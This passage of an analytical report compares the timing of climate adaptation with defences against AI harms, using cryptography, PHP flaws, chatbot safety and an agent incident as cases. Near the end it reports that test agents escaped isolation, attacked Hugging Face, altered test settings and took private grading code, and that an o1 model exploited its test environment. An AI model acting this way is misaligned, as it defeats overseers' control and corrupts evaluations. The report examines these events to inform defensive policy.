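Acemoglu and Lensman's argument is strongest when studies elsewhere will reveal the truth and the district couldn't stop once it had started, while Gans's is strongest when only use will reveal it and the district can stop. Real harms vary in both respects. A laboratory can test whether a model gives good advice on growing a virus, and the release of a virus can't be undone, so there is little reason to learn about that danger through use.

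A small trial may provide the information with smaller losses than either course. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether a developer may release a system at once or must test it in a sandbox, a limited and supervised setting. After a sandbox trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether the system is released to the public or withdrawn. In their model this works better than a tax on the expected harm, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each of them expects. But a trial only helps with harms that appear on a small scale, so testing a system in one school won't show what happens to an election when millions of people use it.

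The table supports one kind of defence whichever economist is right. If the district can learn only by using the tutor, the ability to stop is worth up to $198 million, because the district wouldn't adopt the tutor without it. Keeping enough teachers and textbooks to manage without AI is therefore a valuable defence, and the district has to arrange it beforehand. The district also has to measure how pupils are doing, or it will learn nothing from a year of use. Even the argument for faster adoption therefore supports some early spending on this fallback and on measurement.

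### Matching AI defences to the climate categories

The climate models divide policy into mitigation and several kinds of adaptation, and most AI measures fit one of these categories reasonably well.

| Climate category | Climate example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation | Emission cuts | Limits on which systems companies build or who can use them |
| Anticipatory adaptation | A sea wall | More secure software in water systems, stockpiles of protective equipment |
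| Reactive adaptation | Pumping out a flood | Restoring systems after an attack, compensating victims, rerunning an election |
| Adaptation research | New crops and vaccines | Better tools for repairing software, antivirals that work against many viruses |
| Adaptive capacity | Education, early warning | Trained security staff, disease monitoring, incident reporting |

As with climate adaptation, one organisation's work can fall into several rows.

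The biggest mismatch is in the row for mitigation. Emission cuts come first in AD-WITCH because the energy system and the climate take decades to respond to them. A limit on access to an AI model can work immediately but weakens as other developers catch up. The climate models' reason for starting mitigation early therefore doesn't apply to AI. The reason to limit access early is instead that a temporary limit gives people more time to build defences. This resembles the exception that Ingham and colleagues found in climate policy, where slower warming makes it cheaper to adapt.

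Attackers also differ from the sea in that they look for weak defences. A criminal who finds one bank well protected will try another, so the benefit of a defence can be smaller than the damage it prevents at the place it protects. The benefit can also be larger, if the whole industry improves its defences and criminals decide the attacks are no longer worth the effort. The formula for residual damage in the climate models includes neither effect.

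### Whether the reasons for late adaptation apply to AI

In AD-WITCH, the planner puts off most adaptation spending because damage is small in the early decades and grows slowly, defences take only five years to build, and the planner knows the future. Whether each of these reasons applies to AI needs to be checked separately.

Without any policy, damage in AD-WITCH doubles about every 14 years between 2035 and 2100. There is no comparable figure for AI harm, and the nearest measurement is of capability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated in November that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

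At that pace, the length of tasks that models can handle would double ten times, growing about a thousandfold, during the three years it might take to build a defence. Climate damage in AD-WITCH would complete about a fifth of one doubling in the same period. If a defence took five years, as protective capital does in AD-WITCH, task length would double nearly 17 times, though nobody knows whether the pace will hold for that long.

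These figures measure the length of tasks, not the amount of harm. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that they are tidier than most real work. Doubling a task's length also doesn't always increase its difficulty by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Harm also depends on who wants to attack and what else they need, since an AI that can work for a week is not much help to a criminal who can't get hold of a virus. It depends on how good the defences are too.

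Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticises the estimate by comparing forecasts from benchmarks with figures from inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the forecasts are 33 times OpenAI's own figure for real work and 41 times Google's. If only the level were wrong and not the pace, the gap would matter less than it seems to, because 33 times is about five doublings, which would put real work a year and a half behind the benchmarks. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports METR's estimate of the growth rate, at least for its test tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

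Even if the horizon doubled only once a year, it would grow eightfold in three years. So by any of these measures, AI capability is growing much faster than climate damage, and it would be surprising if all AI harms grew slowly. Some might, because of bottlenecks outside the computer, but the climate result gives no reason to assume that they will.

Lead times for AI defences vary widely. A company can install a software fix in a day, while replacing a power grid's control systems takes years. As with the cash payments in Bangladesh, a fast response to an attack often depends on work done long before it. A hospital can restore its records quickly only if it has already backed them up and trained someone to restore them.

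A long lead time also matters more when harm grows fast. In the earlier sea-wall example, where damage grew by 4% a year, adding fifteen years to the lead time brought the payment forward by only about four years. If the avoided damage doubled every year, adding three years to the lead time would bring the payment forward by almost three years. A government facing fast-growing harm can't make up for slow construction by accepting a little more damage in the meantime.

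Perfect foresight is the assumption that fits AI worst, because governments don't know which AI harms will become serious. They have partial foresight during an adaptation buffer, because tests of the best models show what cheaper ones will soon be able to do. These tests give information about attackers' tools but not their plans. This foresight also depends on how good the tests are, and models may recognise when they are being tested.

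The assumption that early harm is low did the most to delay adaptation in AD-WITCH, and it is already false for some uses of AI. Bengio and colleagues describe scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images made with AI as well documented, although good data on how common and severe they are is still scarce. AD-MERGE 2.0 is the better comparison for harms like these, because its planner faces substantial damage from the beginning and adapts at once.

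OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for broad access to AI, according to *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward* (Linford, 2026). Planners in the climate models also accept some damage, but only where preventing it would cost more than it saves. To apply that test to AI, somebody has to estimate both what preventing a harm would cost and what it would save.

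The absence of early harm is little evidence about the risk of a biological attack. In Tsur and Withagen's model of an abrupt event, a decade without the event was no reason to delay adaptation, because the first event did the damage. Complacency is worse with AI because, unlike in that model, the yearly chance of an attack probably rises as capable models spread, so the danger may have been smaller in the past years without an attack.

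### The case for waiting

The reasons for delaying adaptation in climate models mostly do not apply to AI defences, but there are other reasons to delay these defences. A government may not know what to defend, its defences may go out of date quickly, and better AI may soon make the same defences much cheaper.

As in Lecocq and Shalizi's model, uncertainty about the target means that each specific defence has to prevent more damage to be worth its cost. If an attack will hit one of ten equally likely targets, the last dollar spent on defending each has to prevent $10 of damage if that target is hit. An attacker who uses AI could choose among thousands of companies, so expensive protection for every one of them is hard to justify. Protecting them all is easier to justify if AI lets the attacker hit many at once. If one attack would hit all ten targets, none of the ten defences is wasted, and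 the last dollar spent on each has to prevent only $1 of damage.

Defences that age quickly are also harder to justify. Suppose a tool for detecting AI-written phishing emails loses half its value each year because the emails keep improving. With an interest rate of 3% and a lead time of one year, the timing rule requires each dollar spent on the tool to prevent about 55 cents of damage a year. For a network of trained security staff that loses 5% of its value a year, the figure is about 8 cents. If the damage each dollar could prevent grew by 4% a year, as in the sea-wall example, a planner would buy the tool about 48 years after investing in the staff. If it doubled every year, the gap would be under three years. Fast ageing is therefore a good reason to pay for durable defences first, but it doesn't justify a long delay in buying the others when preventable damage is growing that quickly.

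Waiting for cheaper defences has a similar limit. Suppose an AI-assisted security check of a country's hospitals costs $10 million now, and the price halves every year. The attacks that the check would prevent are expected to cost $2 million this year, and this figure doubles every year.

| When the government pays | Cost of the check | Damage while waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
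| After one year | $5 million | $2 million | $7 million |
| After two years | $2.5 million | $6 million | $8.5 million |
| After three years | $1.25 million | $14 million | $15.25 million |

Waiting one year saves the government money, but each further year costs more than it saves, because the price falls by less each year while the expected damage from attacks rises. If the expected damage stayed at $2 million a year, the government would save the most by waiting two years, since the price would drop by $2.5 million in the second year and by less than $2 million in the third.

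Defenders can't always use better AI as soon as it exists. Bernardi and colleagues hope that companies will use the most advanced systems to find and fix security flaws before widely available models can exploit them. Toner thinks this can partly work in some cases but doesn't want to rely on it alone. Someone still has to install each fix, and an operator with old equipment and no security staff may not do so before attackers have the same tool. Hiring and training security staff early makes later, cheaper AI more useful, so the prospect of better tools is partly a reason to spend on staff now.

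When it is unclear which threats to defend against, the usual answer is to build general capacity, because it is useful against many attacks and tends to go out of date slowly. Toner suggests disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines that work against many strains, none of which requires knowing which pathogen an attacker will choose. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes monitoring of the AI ecosystem and incident response among its research priorities. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) applies a method from defence planning to AI, in which a government prepares abilities it would need in many different emergencies instead of trying to predict one of them.

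A government can also prepare a specific defence without buying it, just as the town council could finish its survey and permits early. For example, the government could sign contracts with companies that will restore damaged systems, or agree in advance who may disconnect a power plant from the internet. Such steps cost little and shorten the lead time if the threat turns out to be real.

However, general capacity has limits, and governments could use it as an excuse to avoid harder choices. Face masks don't protect a power grid, and a monitoring service that detects an outbreak saves few lives without treatments or hospital beds.

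If AI systems could escape human control, there might be no defence worth building. In the version of WITCH with a catastrophe that adaptation couldn't reduce, planners spent more on mitigation and less on adaptation. For AI, the equivalent is to put more effort into limiting the dangerous systems themselves.

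## What recent AI harms show about early and late defences

Several AI harms have now occurred, or come close enough that governments and companies had to respond, so we can compare the arguments about timing with actual dates. The table covers four of these harms.

| Case | First usable evidence | Time the main defence needs | State of the defence when the danger arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum-resistant encryption | 1994 | 10 to 20 years after a standard appears | Standards ready, installation incomplete |
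| Flaws in the PHP language | 2024, though researchers couldn't exploit them | Months to write a fix, hours or days to install it | Fix released after the first attempted attacks |
| Chatbots and young users | 2023 | Weeks to months | Age limits that relied on users' own word |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 2024 | Not public | Isolation that failed |

### Encryption built before the machine that could break it

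Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key and check each other's identity. Most of the internet has relied on two versions of it, RSA and elliptic curves, which use mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve them, though nobody has built one that large. In 2015 the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that a switch to new methods had to begin, and in August 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian standards, released the first three standards for these methods, according to NIST's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

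A cryptographic standard protects nobody until people use it. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, estimate that this has taken 10 to 20 years in the past, because companies have to build the new method into products and customers then have to buy and install them. A transition that started in 2024 would therefore finish between 2034 and 2044.

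The defence also has to be ready well before the machine is. Spies can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once they have a quantum computer. A rule usually credited to the mathematician Michele Mosca gives the condition for safety:

years the data must stay secret + years until the switch is complete ≤ years until someone can break the old encryption

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years, the hospital will finish switching to quantum-resistant encryption in 4 years, and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption arrives in 10. Records sent just before the switch must stay secret until year 24, so they could be exposed for 14 years. To avoid any exposure, the hospital would have had to finish switching ten years ago. A sea wall doesn't need this much lead time, because it only has to be finished before the flood.

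Digital signatures, which prove identity, are different because a forged signature is useful only at the moment of the forgery. New signatures therefore don't have to be in place until there is a quantum computer that can forge the current ones. Cloudflare's *The post-quantum EO is an important milestone* (2026) makes this distinction, but warns that replacing signatures is the harder job because browsers, servers and the bodies that issue certificates all have to change together.

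Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, so it can measure how far the switch to post-quantum cryptography has got. Fewer than 3% of users' connections to its network had post-quantum encryption at the start of 2024, and more than 60% had it by February 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026). By June the share had passed two-thirds. Only about 10% of the servers behind those websites supported it in February, up from less than 1% at the start of 2025. Servers probably lag because thousands of separate organisations run them, whereas a handful of companies make nearly all browsers and update them automatically. Post-quantum signatures had barely got beyond pilots.

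An executive order in June 2026 brought the American deadlines forward. Federal agencies must now protect their most sensitive systems with the new encryption by the end of 2030 and adopt the new signatures by the end of 2031. NIST's 2024 guidance had allowed the old methods until 2035. The order doesn't bind hospitals, banks or water companies. NIST, the agency behind the standards, was also short of staff, and one of its officials told CyberScoop that it had made progress despite recent losses.

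### What AI found in the old encryption and the new

All these plans assumed that a quantum computer would be the first to break the old methods. In 2026 AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptography themselves. In July the AI company Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its model had significantly weakened HAWK, a quantum-resistant signature scheme. No production systems were affected.

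A larger result followed on 16 November, when Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers a new quantum attack on lattices, the mathematics behind two of NIST's new standards. Two weeks later it published the work, along with proofs that strengthen the case for a different, less efficient kind of lattice system. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day, found that the attack would need vastly more computation against the standards than older attacks, which are already far from feasible. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions.

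The panel worried about how slowly the new attack's difficulty grows with the size of the problem. In a simplified example, an old attack takes 2^n steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes n^(log₂ n). Doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies the work of the old attack by 2^256, but the work of the new one by only about 131,000, so enlarging the problem adds much less protection than before. NIST's standards reach their higher security levels in another way, so this isn't directly a weakness in them, but the panel expects the attack to improve. It still advised organisations to keep switching from the old methods, because a quantum computer could break those with far fewer resources.

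On 2 December the US government also disclosed that AI companies had told officials of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their switch at once. A day later NIST (2026) reaffirmed its confidence in the new standards and urged everyone else to hurry too. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. The two companies are restricting access to the findings and haven't published their methods.

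Nobody outside a small group knows exactly what they found. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the guesses. One respected developer infers from the NSA's guidance that an ordinary computer may be able to attack common elliptic curves. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", a word cryptographers also use for attacks that are still impractical. If this is right and the attack becomes practical, the argument that replacing signatures can wait until a quantum computer exists no longer holds.

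A replacement already existed. According to the joint statement, the new standards use different mathematics that doesn't share these weaknesses. A defence designed against quantum computers therefore also protects against flaws that AI found, which hardly anyone had planned for. NIST's selection process took about eight years. If it had begun only in December 2026, organisations would have had to wait for a design before they could start installing it.

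Some of this was luck, since AI could have found the serious weakness in the new mathematics instead. Defenders can rely less on luck by combining two methods, so that an attacker has to break both. The combination that Cloudflare measures on the web pairs an elliptic curve method with a lattice method. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be 1%. Defenders can also build systems whose encryption can be swapped without disrupting them. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) surveys this ability in detail. It is useful whichever method fails, much as the council's finished survey and permits were useful before it knew how fast the sea would rise.

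The lead time also depended partly on effort. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved the completion of their own switch to quantum-resistant encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, but few others can do the same. A security executive quoted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) expects the most trouble at critical infrastructure and other organisations that lack the money or staff. Soghoian adds that a rushed switch costs more than a planned one and can knock important systems offline. Ordinary users have little to do except keep their software up to date, according to *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026).

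So far no one has reported an attack that uses the new findings. The early work on standards looks well worthwhile, but installation has been slow, so many organisations now face a hurried and expensive job.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. Two of its flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, went unrepaired for more than a decade. Whittaker (2026) recounts in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers noticed worrying bugs in 2024 but couldn't find a way to exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif used AI to turn such bugs into working attacks, which under the right conditions could let a stranger run code on someone else's server. The team told the PHP Foundation, which supports the language.

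The 2024 judgement was reasonable given what attackers could do then. It stopped being reasonable when AI made difficult attacks easier to write, but nobody rechecked it. Whether the bugs were worth fixing anyway depends on how many others looked equally harmless. Suppose a program contains 500 such bugs, each costs $10,000 to fix, and better tools will eventually make one of them dangerous. Fixing them all costs $5 million, and 499 of the repairs prevent nothing. That is still worthwhile if the remaining bug would do more than $5 million of damage, which is plausible for software that runs on most of the web.

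But the work would fall to people who would not benefit from it. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and paid contractors with limited time, who read every report and try to reproduce it before giving a verdict. Millions of websites rely on them without paying, so PHP's security has the same free-rider problem as emission cuts.

This shortage lengthened the lead time. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that a lack of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus held up work on one flaw for months. Website operators then had very little time to respond. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) reports that on 20 October PHP announced a critical release for the next day, without revealing what was wrong. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as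 First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that identifiers for the flaws leaked, PHP brought the release forward, and security companies saw attempted attacks even before the fixes came out.

Many operators took their sites offline on 21 October while they prepared to update. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that others, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access. These measures were purely reactive and protected a site only while access was restricted. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the closures were precautions and don't show that anyone had hacked the sites. Five days after the release, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys but no known mass exploitation.

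A patch lasts longer than a closure, but it protects only against the flaw it repairs. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws in November, including one left by an incomplete October fix. Each patch depended on people who can audit code and judge reports, and on systems that deliver updates to servers within hours. These provided the lasting protection, and someone had paid for most of them before October. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026) describes two years of changes to how PHP handles security and asks organisations that depend on PHP for continued funding.

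### Giving defenders the models first

The PHP flaws also tested the hope that defenders will use advanced AI before attackers do. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers found the flaws in audits that used models from OpenAI and Google, and that OpenAI said AI had found them first. Defenders do seem to have discovered the flaws before attackers, but this protected users less than it might have, because the repair took months and word of the flaws got out shortly before it was finished.

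AI companies now run programmes to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets selected organisations use its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding software flaws. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, by the British security think tank BISI, lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft among the members. Anthropic has committed up to $100 million in usage credits, as well as direct support for open-source security. Working with Mozilla, it reported several severe flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla fixed.

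Since November 2026 Anthropic has offered its strongest public model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model. Anthropic therefore decides who gets the ability first, which makes the adaptation buffer that Toner described a matter of company policy.

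A head start helps only to the extent that defenders can repair flaws in that time. If a model finds 100 flaws a week and the maintainers can fix 10, the list of unfixed flaws grows by 90 a week, and somebody has to keep it secret. A large browser maker has engineers to do the repairs, but a volunteer project may have none to spare, so money for maintainers could add more protection than further access to the model. The programmes can't help much if an attacker steals the model or another developer soon releases an equally capable one to everybody.

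### Chatbots and young users

The companies that run chatbots didn't need years of construction to protect children, yet most of the specific protections arrived after children had died.

A warning had come in March 2023, when the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. He was an adult, but the case showed that a chatbot could fail a vulnerable person badly. At the time, Character.AI, on which people talk to invented characters, required American users to be at least 13 but relied on them to report their age truthfully. OpenAI set the same minimum age for ChatGPT and required a parent's permission for anyone under 18. OpenAI has also said that it has trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm.

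In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had grown attached to a Character.AI chatbot took his own life. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. On the day the lawsuit became public, Character.AI announced changes for users under 18 and a reminder in every chat that the character wasn't a real person. It had recently added a message pointing users who mentioned suicide to a helpline. The company introduced a separate model for teenagers in December and reports for parents in March 2025. In November 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

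The parents of a 16-year-old Californian, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his death that April. OpenAI acknowledged the same day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. It introduced parental controls about five weeks later. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from how they used ChatGPT, to apply stricter settings to those who seemed to be minors. California also passed a law, in force since January 2026, that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

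The lead time was probably longer than five weeks, since OpenAI may have begun the work before the lawsuit. But even several months would have been short compared with the nearly three years that ChatGPT had been available. The companies had a usable warning and a defence they could build quickly, but they built most of it only after a public lawsuit, much as governments act after floods.

One part of the failure might have been hard to foresee. If safeguards weaken over long conversations, a company that tests only short ones won't notice, and the problem may first appear after many weeks of real use. Gans argues that people learn about this kind of harm by using a technology. But the companies could have run long test conversations themselves, and teenagers were a poor choice of group to learn from.

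Most of these protections are lasting features, although people have to keep adjusting them as the models change. How well they work is unclear. A teenager can lie about their age, parental controls work only if a parent sets them up, and there is no public data on how many crises the changes have prevented. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court ruled in those cases on whether the chatbot had caused the deaths.

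### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. During the tests, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI System 'Mythos' Uncovers Vulnerabilities in Encryption Standards, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's international incident monitor, mentions this attack and one on the company Modal Labs.

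METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unapproved message board, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI has also described an episode on 19 July in which five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed the settings of a test and obtained the private code that graded it (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*).

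OpenAI had seen a small version of this before. In September 2024, 22 months before the attack on Hugging Face, it published a safety report on its o1 model that described a hacking exercise in which the intended target wasn't running. The model instead found a mistake in the test system's set-up and used it to get the answer. This case involved one model and did no damage outside the test, so it gave little idea of what hundreds of agents might do together, but it showed that an agent can attack the test environment itself.

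Unlike the chatbot companies, OpenAI already had the right kind of defence. Isolation is durable, and the company had set it up before the test began, but it didn't work. In AD-WITCH, a planner who pays for protective capital always gets the protection, whereas a real defence may have a hole that nobody finds until something gets through. If an opponent is searching for holes, the defender has to keep paying for regular test attacks to know whether the defence still works.

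The steps that followed mostly aimed to establish what had happened and who was responsible. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and had METR's independent account of it within weeks. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. A ruling could make it expensive for companies to ignore such early evidence, which would affect defences well beyond OpenAI. But the case is only weeks old, and a lawsuit alone can't isolate the next group of agents.

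### How little incident records can prove

All four cases became well known because something went wrong or nearly did. A defence that worked without attracting attention would rarely appear on such a list, so it is impossible to calculate from the list how well early defences work. For example, a record of 50 incidents, 10 in places that had an early defence and 40 in places that didn't, would fit two very different histories.

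| | Threats met with an early defence | Incidents among them | Threats met without one | Incidents among them | Incidents the defence prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First history | 50 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 75% of those expected |
| Second history | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 | None |

To tell them apart, someone would have to count the threats that never became incidents.

Even visible incidents are hard to count from the monitors that collect them. The OECD's monitor separates incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. Its entry *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (July 2026) classifies that month's cryptographic results as a hazard because nobody had broken into anything. The entry that mentions Hugging Face combines the attack by OpenAI's agents with Anthropic's research on encryption, though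 the two have little in common. AI writes the monitor's summaries. Counting its entries would therefore give a poor estimate of how many harms occurred, let alone how many a better-timed defence would have stopped.

We also have no record of what would have happened if the defences had come earlier or later. Haer and colleagues could test dykes built early and dykes built late against the same simulated floods, but nobody can rerun October 2026 with the PHP bugs already fixed, or with the websites left open. The absence of mass hacking might mean that the patches and closures worked, or that the attack was harder to carry out on real websites than people feared. Irei asks in the postmortem whether the response was an emergency measure or mass hysteria, and the outcome is consistent with either.

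The encryption case will be even harder to judge. Spies don't announce that they are recording messages, and the companies and officials who know how serious the weaknesses are have kept the details secret. If the switch succeeds, no one will be able to count the messages it kept from being read.
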